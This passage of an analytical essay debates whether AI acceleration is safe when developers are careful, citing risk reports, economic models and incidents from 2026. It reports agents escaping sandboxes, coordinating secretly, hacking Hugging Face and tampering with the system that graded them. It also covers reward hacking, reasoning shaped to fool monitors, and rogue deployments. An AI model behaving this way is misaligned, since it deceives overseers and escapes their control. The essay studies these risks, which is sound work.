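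That concession greatly weakens Andreessen's point. The agents in that case communicated in secret and hid their cheating, and their break-in affected the company in the same way whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense. The remaining disagreement is about scale, since a break-in is far less serious than extinction.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his case depends only on the plain sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to doubt that a machine could work out everything by thought alone, but it is little reassurance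 about computer security, where a machine can run its experiments in software at great speed. Alexander's reply supports the forecast that AI will surpass us but does not show that we would lose control of it.

Other sceptics accept that AI is powerful but doubt that it will improve itself explosively. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the technologist Ramez Naam's argument, made in September, that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain would need exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous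 open problems in about three years. METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which counts against Naam's claim about the trend but is compatible with diminishing returns.

Even if Naam is right, he has answered only part of the argument for pacing. In Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, writers from the Institute for Progress, a pro-innovation think tank, divide the July letter's case into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good response. Naam disputes the first. But the July attack did not require an intelligence explosion, and a criminal using a model to design a virus would not need one either.

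Cowen has also tested how seriously people take the danger by challenging those who fear catastrophe to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that the advice he had received from people worried about safety was mostly optimistic about AI shares, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. This advice fits their views, because they expect AI to become very powerful before it becomes very dangerous. Betting on extinction is also pointless, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

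Interest rates are harder to dismiss as evidence. People who expected either disaster or sudden riches within a few years would have less reason to save, which should push rates up. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on AI catastrophe and takes the danger very seriously, headed this part of a discussion "Where Cowen Has Me" in the outline of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Low rates would show that most investors do not expect a rapid transformation, but those investors could be wrong.

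### Finding problems through use

Andreessen argues that the precautionary principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people learned to use fire. Engineers made steam boilers, cars and aircraft safer by building them, seeing how they failed and correcting the faults. On this view, a developer learns more about its model by letting millions of people try it than by keeping it in the laboratory, and a society that delays a technology also delays learning how to live with it.

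This method works only if people can survive the first failure and learn from it, and have time to make corrections before the next one. AI may not meet these conditions. The economist Samuel Hammond, in remarks that thezvi reprinted, wrote that human frictions used to create automatic buffers between models, which gave researchers time to probe new abilities and companies time to strengthen their defences. He expects automated research to remove these buffers. He noted that a straight-line extrapolation of release dates implied a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027, though he doubted that anyone would release models so often. He wants developers to restore the buffers deliberately, by coordinated delays if necessary.

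Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI discovered a serious problem by running its agents, and it took extra precautions afterwards. But according to thezvi, the agents had access to a shared message board for months of training, and OpenAI noticed only after they had hacked another company. Defenders can also be slow to respond to problems they know about. Ben Colman, whose company detects deepfakes, told PYMNTS that new methods of attack spread in weeks while defence moves "at the speed of procurement". The argument that developers learn from use therefore supports releasing models in small steps, with enough time between releases to learn from each one. It supports faster development only if people can find and fix faults just as fast.

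### Decentralised progress and defensive acceleration

Accelerationists also fear that a slowdown would let a few companies and officials decide who may build advanced AI. Those few could abuse that authority or make a mistake that no rival is free to correct. Many independent developers can check one another and try different approaches. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, which they regard as essential to American technological supremacy. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, worries that the leading companies would write limits to protect their own position.

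Hammond answers that liberal societies have always accepted some common authority, because without one people cannot protect their freedom from each other. Mowshowitz adds that leaving everyone free does not guarantee that power stays spread out. If one company automates its research first and gets many generations ahead of the rest, the race will have concentrated power in that company, and no public body will be able to restrain it. Decentralisation also does not reduce the number of people who could cause a disaster. It makes the world safer only if the many who want to defend themselves can keep up with the few who attack.

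Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, started from that last condition. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in which the "d" can also stand for decentralisation or democracy. Unlike effective accelerationists, who want to speed up technology in general, Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm or control them, such as air filters against airborne disease, software that programmers can prove free of certain faults, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims. His proposal is a decentralised form of the differential development that Bostrom recommends.

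But many AI abilities help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds faults in software helps the company that wants to repair them and the criminal who wants to exploit them, and whoever acts first has the advantage. Better defences may also arrive only after a dangerous model does. Buterin recognised this in a follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he suggested making the people who develop, deploy and use AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would consider a worldwide "soft pause" that cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies, which could authorise either all the chips or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured company.

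### Which accelerationists want every developer to be cautious

Buterin's proposal shows that a person can favour faster technology and still want a limit that binds everyone. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, gave the reason as a slogan: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, accelerationists should support pacing because orderly development reaches powerful AI sooner than reckless development. That is true if haste causes setbacks that take more time than it saves. OpenAI's experience provides some evidence for this, since the company had to interrupt training after its agents misbehaved. A worse accident could turn the public against AI for decades. But the argument gives a developer no reason to slow down when accidents are unlikely or when a rival would bear the consequences, and a company about to run out of money may prefer to move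 fast anyway.

Dean Ball also accepts a version of the condition. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he warned that fear of self-improving AI could lead to bans on valuable research, and he defended using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice. Yet he wants laws and norms worldwide to ensure that people stay in control of how AI is developed. He believes things will probably go extremely well with "even moderate prudence", by which he means prudence across whole institutions and countries. thezvi doubts that the industry is on course for even that much prudence. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), Dorsey supports independent evaluation but does not support limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. He would subject every developer to scrutiny without requiring any of them to slow down.

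Others think safe acceleration does not require every developer to be cautious, because they do not believe AI will cause a catastrophe. Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax, and Huang promised him that a slowdown would not happen. Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that companies large and small should be allowed to build AI as fast as they can, while governments and businesses use it to strengthen society's defences. On this view, a single careless developer is an ordinary problem for the police and the courts.

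Others expect the condition to fail, whether or not it is desirable. When asked in August 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered, "Not much." James Pethokoukis, who favours continued progress, wrote in *FP! Week In Review #43* that he did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down without government action, or government to do much to make them. However, the July letter made him wonder whether he was wrong.

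David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told AI companies in a post that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence would be to agree among themselves not to build it (Huang and Isaac, *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*). He regards their request for regulation first as close to blackmail. His advice would work if the companies that feared superintelligence were the only ones able to build it, and if each could trust the others to keep the agreement.

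## Can one careful developer move fast and keep its own risk low?

Amodei is the best-known defender of the first premise, that a careful enough developer can advance quickly at an acceptable risk. In his November essay, he recalls that when he was new to the field, some people saw AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagreed, because developers can change the odds by how they train, examine and safeguard a model. Mowshowitz, one of his harshest critics, partly agrees. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones.

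By September, Amodei no longer thought that investing in prevention was enough unless progress also slowed. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So senior people at two leading developers no longer defend the claim that a careful developer can move at top speed and keep its own risk low. They and their critics still disagree about whether care is enough at a slower but still fast pace, and whether it stops being enough at any pace once AI is much smarter than people.

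### The race to the top

Part of Amodei's reason for building AI is the race to the top, in which a careful developer makes its rivals safer too. He describes three ways this can work. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques a company publishes. Responsible practices attract talented staff, so other employers feel pressure to match them. Detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this.

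He denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

In the earlier example of five developers, four were careful, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one was careless, with a 5% chance. A careful company's presence lowers the total risk if its example brings the careless company's chance below about 4.8%, which seems a modest requirement. But if its presence makes the careless company hurry, and so raises that chance, the total risk would be lower without it. Amodei offers his experience with recruits as evidence that a careful company's example helps, but nobody has measured how much its presence makes others hurry.

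In a recent case, each side was partly right. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's systems, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Mowshowitz praised both companies, but he reports that neither has given the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. His main objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety practices. The second race doesn't make up for the first if even the best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires. The race to the top therefore can't support the first premise, because it can spread good practices only if some developer already has them.

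### What the risk reports conclude

Anthropic publishes long arguments about the risk from its own models. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. By August 2026 the rating had risen to "low". It was still "low" in September in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on tests and risks issued with the model. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the rating was also "low" in November for the stronger Mythos 5.2, and he tentatively agrees with it.

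The August rating rests on eight claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm. It thinks a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It expects little harm from models that misbehave only in particular contexts, and sees a low risk of somebody corrupting a model on purpose. If a model did turn out to be dangerous, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe, although it calls this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both pervasive and unnoticed.

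Such claims combine by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model has pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed, a 10% chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it, and a 40% chance that the barriers fail. The combined chance is 0.08%. If a stronger model raises the 10% to 80% and nothing else changes, the combined chance is 0.64%, well above the strictest ceiling considered earlier, 0.1%. Greater ability alone has raised the risk eightfold, although the model's goals are no worse and the company is no less careful. In practice, greater ability would probably also weaken the barriers.

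Anthropic has faced a mild version of this. Mythos 5.2 can conceal more than its predecessors could. Anthropic acknowledged that the model's greater abilities weakened some of the supporting evidence, but it kept its conclusions because it considered them better supported than they needed to be. Mowshowitz finds this acceptable for now, but he fears that if Anthropic treats each new model as a small change from the last, it may keep repeating the argument after it has stopped being true. Anthropic also lists ways it could already be wrong. Its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

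METR has checked some of this work. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR doubts the methodology but agrees that the risk is low. For a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on extensive private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low.

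The widest check covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected agents to become able to make them substantially harder to shut down within months. It had more independence than in earlier reviews, though any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR also left out some unflattering claims because it could not firmly defend them and they mattered little to its main conclusions.

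On this evidence, the careful developers' models of mid-2026 probably did not pose a large risk of catastrophe. That supports the first premise for those models, but their risk was rated low partly because of what they could not yet do.

### Safety research done by AI

If AI could speed up safety research as much as capability research, a developer would have less need to slow down. A study from August 2026 gives some support to this hope. Anthropic's model Claude worked as an automated researcher on ten alignment failures (cases of a model behaving in ways its makers did not want) and fixed all ten. It also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026).

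Ten out of ten is a good result, but people had already identified these failures. Much of the danger that Anthropic considers in its risk report comes from misalignment that nobody has noticed, and success on known faults is little evidence of how many remain unknown. The researcher also tried to cheat in 2.4% of attempts, which would be about 24 in every thousand. People can tolerate this if they can check the work quickly, as they can when a fix either passes an independent test or doesn't. Cheating is more serious when the work is an argument that a new model is safe, since checking such an argument may take as long as writing it.

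Anthropic warned investors about this problem in the filing for its stock-market flotation. It said that misaligned behaviour by its models could undermine its safety research, and that models assigned to assess other models had also misbehaved (described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*). In a November post on evals, which are tests of models, the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (reported in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Automated research can produce more tests, but it can't by itself show that they test the right thing.

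### The incidents of 2026

The strongest evidence against the first premise comes from agents that took unauthorised actions in the real world. The most serious case occurred at OpenAI, which had switched off its product safeguards to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain the agents. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that by 26 May agents had reached the internet and a team at OpenAI had noticed. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

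In early July, the agents exchanged so many messages through an internal software service that it broke down. Staff investigated and locked the service down but did not yet understand the scale of the activity (ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*). Agents then got out by another route, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded source code. They did much of this within 13 hours. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

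Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who investigated the attack, found that the agents continued after they had the answers to their test and turned to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to replace it.

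Anthropic's agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents, all during cybersecurity tests that one evaluation partner had built. A configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet, although Anthropic had relied on the tests being isolated and Claude's instructions described a simulation with no connection. In one incident, an early model obtained administrator access and reached an individual's personal information.

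Nobody noticed these incidents as they happened. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, in August while collecting material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incident of similar severity. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not coordinate with others or try to evade oversight, as far as Anthropic could tell.

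On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during one of the institute's tests. ITPro reported that Meta also said its AI systems had misbehaved.

### Carelessness, or a limit on what care can do?

Much of this looks like ordinary carelessness. OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign that agents were online and the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its product guardrails would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. Checking that a test computer is offline is not a deep scientific problem, and both companies have since added monitoring. These containment failures are therefore a reason for more caution, and they don't show that caution is futile.

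David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, also thinks that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson finds OpenAI's safety culture inadequate even though he is not especially worried about human extinction. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and had left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

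It had also repeatedly let its grading of models affect the reasoning they write out before they act. Developers monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble, but a model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly. OpenAI plans to rely more on this kind of monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so a mistake in training could weaken one of the main safeguards without anyone noticing.

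But better containment doesn't address why the agents tried to get out. Cotra calls concentrating on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look harder for gaps. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model behind most of the attack to be more persistent and to cooperate better with other agents. OpenAI concedes in its report that persistence can amplify misalignment, but a developer can't simply remove these qualities, because they make agents useful.

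Anthropic's early explanation of its own incidents was also too narrow. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, the company said the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. At the end of August, it named two faults in the models in addition to the misconfiguration. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that contradicted its assumptions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk real harm to finish a task.

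ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese account of the August announcement, describes Anthropic's detailed investigation of one possible cause. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in training environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. If an environment is faulty, the model can collect the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic saw signs of this in February and undid three days of training. In April it paused changes to its environments for about a month to examine them, and found problems such as cheating, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of them.

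It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to escape its sandbox, attack internal and external systems, and change its own reward. Before this training, the model did nothing comparable, and neither did Anthropic's released models.

This experiment is the best evidence that the problem has a cause developers can find and fix. If cheating in training teaches models to cheat elsewhere, cleaner training should produce better models. Anthropic adds that reward hacking is not the only cause of misalignment. The experiment shows that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but not that a model trained in clean environments would be safe, let alone a much stronger one.

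The work also takes time. A month-long freeze before each of Anthropic's three training runs between July and October would have taken up most of that period, although the company could reuse environments it had already checked. Skipping the freeze to keep pace is careless, so the time it takes limits how fast a careful developer can go. Amodei's September argument for slowing down seems right on this point, and it counts against the strong version of the first premise, that safety work and readiness to withhold a model are enough at any speed.

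People are also finding it harder to check AI without help from AI. Cotra's team had six days at OpenAI to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the researchers did not believe it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. More staff and time would have helped, but people could not read 481 million transcripts, so at that scale the safety argument depends partly on the honesty of the AI that reads them.

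The same kinds of mistakes will also do more damage as models improve. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a guess, but it shows why an error rate that was tolerable in 2026 might not be a year later. If a company takes more care and makes half as many mistakes, but each does ten times as much damage, the total damage is still five times higher.

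### The case for stopping

Some critics think that even excellent care would fail against AI that is much smarter than people. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue this most fully in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument begins with how developers train a model, which is by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its behaviour scores well. Developers don't write the model's goals into it, and they have little understanding of what they have produced.

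Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to achieve a result does not make it want that result. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception. A superintelligence with goals slightly different from ours would have both reason and ability to stop us from interfering. Developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but they would get no second attempt with a system that can overpower humanity. Until then, a system may behave well only because misbehaving would not yet have worked. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

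If they are right, the popular claim that acceleration is safe when every developer is cautious is false. Any one of five conscientious companies could still cause the same disaster. The claim could hold only if "caution" included a readiness to stop altogether, and developers who stopped would no longer be accelerating.

Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion from observing the companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that Anthropic looks good to anyone who thinks the problems are hard but within reach of its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he considers the outlook grim for everyone. He also accuses OpenAI of treating a deep problem as a mostly prosaic one in its account of the July attack (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). He doubts that anyone has worked out how people would stay in charge of systems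 far more capable than themselves. He thinks Anthropic has no plan, whereas some critics say it intends to hand power over to AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*).

The incidents fit the first half of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument quite well. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that would sacrifice their own tasks to help others deceive a scoring system, but training produced them anyway. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because developers can, however imperfectly, inspect a model's internals and retrain it when it is heading in the wrong direction. Natural selection involved nothing like either. The second half of the argument depends on a sharp divide between systems that people can correct and systems they can't. If abilities grow gradually and unevenly, developers may see failures in systems that are dangerous but still beatable, and learn enough from them to handle the next ones.

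Amodei expects the study of today's models to make later ones safer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects what he calls doomerism, which includes the belief that disaster is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. That is a fair criticism of some people, but it doesn't answer the argument that developers have only one attempt to make AI safe. His promise to stop if he came to believe safe AI was impossible is a more useful reply, but Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains how he would find this out.

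Anthropic has provided a small test of whether a careful company notices when it reaches a danger point. Its policy requires further precautions when it observes or expects AI to double its rate of progress. It judged that using Mythos 5.2 internally had not doubled the rate. It estimated progress at 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of its 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. The next day, in an update to its IPO filing, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR thinks it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

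Anthropic did find the answer, and it told the public. But it also told investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Signs that a model is beyond anyone's control could be harder to measure than a rate of progress, and the company would have a strong commercial reason to interpret a borderline result as reassuring.

### Evidence that could settle the matter

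Proper investigations of the incidents would be a good start. METR wants independent researchers to find out whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs, whether it appeared suddenly, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). If a company removed the faulty environments and its next, stronger models stopped trying to cheat, even in situations it had not trained them for, that would support Amodei's view. If each stronger model found a new way to misbehave despite cleaner training, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

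Blind tests could also help. An outside team would secretly train a dangerous tendency into a model and see whether the developer's inspectors found it. Anthropic already uses experience with deliberately bad training processes in its risk report. By its own account, this evidence makes unnoticed severe misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion that it is "very unlikely" needs other support. If inspectors' success rate rose as models became more capable, this part of the case would be stronger, while a falling rate would be an early warning. Before training a model, developers could also publish forecasts of how it will behave. Accurate forecasts over several generations would show that developers understand training better than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

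Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that attacks another company has clearly failed, while a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test. Optimists could also explain away every incident as an operational slip, and pessimists could say that no result from a weaker model is evidence about a superintelligence. Testing either view requires predictions about the next few generations of models, and enough time with each generation to discover what the first checks missed. Anthropic took from January to August to discover the earliest of its four incidents.

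## How one careless developer can endanger everyone

A developer that finds and corrects its own mistakes is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Under the second premise, a single careless developer can make the total risk unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the AI race, notes that a company would suffer the damage from a catastrophe even if it held back its own models. Economists would call safety from such a catastrophe a public good, because everyone benefits from it, whoever pays for it.

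Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways individual contributions can combine to produce a public good. Under the summation rule, all contributions are added together; under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts; and under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If everyone works on one wall, its strength depends on their combined effort. If the wall varies in height, attackers climb over the lowest part. If there are several walls, only the highest matters.

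Varian also shows that when effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes a system more reliable under the summation rule but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because any newcomer may make the least effort. Many real cases lie between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" goods, for which small contributions matter most but larger ones still count.

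### Loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks

Loss of control nearly follows the weakest-link rule if an escaped AI system could overpower everyone. One company's precautions don't restrain a system that another company has built and lost control of. But a careless company poses this danger only if its systems are powerful enough. If people or other AI systems could stop an escaped system, the outcome would also depend on the best defender.

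Biological misuse fits the weakest-link rule well, at least for AI companies' safeguards. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will give it. By December 2025, models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting in the laboratory, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Once one model with dangerous skills will answer anyone, other models' refusals protect only against people who don't know about it. An attacker also needs materials and practical skill, so barriers outside the AI industry can still help. The response to an outbreak is closer to best-shot, since one good vaccine can protect everyone even if every other laboratory fails, but the vaccine may come after many people have died.

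Criminals planning cyberattacks can also choose the most permissive tool, but most of the harm adds up attack by attack. A careless developer might make a thousand extra break-ins possible without endangering society as a whole, so the second premise is weaker here. It becomes stronger if one attack can disable systems that everyone relies on, as Amodei fears a network of hijacked computers might soon do. Defence is partly best-shot, because whoever finds a flaw in popular software can help protect all its users, but each user still has to install the repair.

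### Five developers, one of them careless

Suppose the five developers in the earlier example each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 0.2%, still independently of one another. The total risk is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one of the five is careless and has a 30% chance, the total rises to 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.70, or 35.4%. Halving the risk from each of the four careful developers would then lower the total only to 32.8%, while halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to 21.6%.

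This example is closer to summation than to the weakest-link rule, because small independent risks nearly add up, and the careless developer contributes most of the total. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one developer is far more dangerous than the rest combined.

Developers that use similar methods tend to fail together, which changes the total risk. If each still has a 2% chance of failing but they can only fail at the same time, the total is 2%, instead of the 9.6% it would be if they failed independently. With one careless developer, the total can't be lower than that developer's own 30% or higher than 38%, the sum of all five risks. Correlation therefore changes the total much less, proportionally, when one developer is careless.

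But a shared method also makes the 2% figure less trustworthy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the checks all five careful developers use miss a serious fault, and that if they do, each developer's real risk is 30%. The total risk for the five then rises from 9.6% to about 17%. Persuading more companies to use the same checks would not remove this extra risk, but a developer or outside evaluator with a different method might find the fault. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on whether many AI systems are safe together, even though systems that share components can share weaknesses.

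The second premise would be weaker if only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) compares this case with one where the risks are independent. In the winner-only case, each developer's risk counts in proportion to its chance of winning. If the five are equally likely to win, the careless one raises the total only to 7.6%. If carelessness speeds it up enough to give it a 50% chance of winning, the total is 16%. The winner-only assumption might fit loss of control if the winner could prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. It does not fit misuse, because a criminal can do harm with the third-place developer's model.

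### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even a well-meaning, careful developer can endanger everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a powerful model. They disagree only about whether the step would do more good than harm, and whoever judges it most favourably decides for all of them.

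Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, one actor holds back from a harmful step with probability F(−V). The probability that at least one acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

For example, if V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single actor makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it rises to about 50% with four actors and about 58% with five. This happens because the group's outcome depends on the highest estimate, even though the estimates are right on average.

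The model also leaves out that AI companies profit from going ahead. Their views are not a random sample of opinion, because people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build mostly don't start companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act may exclude people who never acquired the ability because they judged the project harmful. On the other hand, developers read much of the same research, so their errors are not fully independent. If all five always made the same error, the chance of a mistake would stay at 16%.

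Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors share their evidence, hold a majority vote or each require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, where harmful and beneficial steps are equally likely, four actors who can't communicate should each act only if they estimate the value at 1 or more. The objection they take most seriously is that much progress came from people who defied the majority, and they concede that a rule of conformity might not have improved the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this as a reason to welcome unilateral action. That is a good argument against conformity as a general habit, but a weaker one where a mistake could be permanent. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting. He expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas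 of farmland.

### How far behind a developer must be

A careless developer can fall so far behind that it adds nothing to today's risk, but for many dangers this only delays the risk. If a leading model could help somebody design a virus in January, a developer six months behind would have such a model in July. The delay prevents the danger only if the developer's models never reach that level, or if society can withstand them by the time they do.

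Researchers have measured this lag mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Their developers may be careful in other respects, but they give up most ways of controlling a model when they publish it. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The main estimates for 2026 are in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. All three estimate how long ago closed models could first do what the best open ones can do now.

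| Estimate | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The private tests may still exaggerate the gap, since testers often run open models through outside providers whose versions can perform slightly worse. Estimates of the trend also differ. AISI found that the lag in cyber abilities had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025, while the 17-benchmark analysis found that the general lag had grown since January 2025. All the estimates of the lag are under a year. They don't show how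 soon open models will match today's best closed models, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April.

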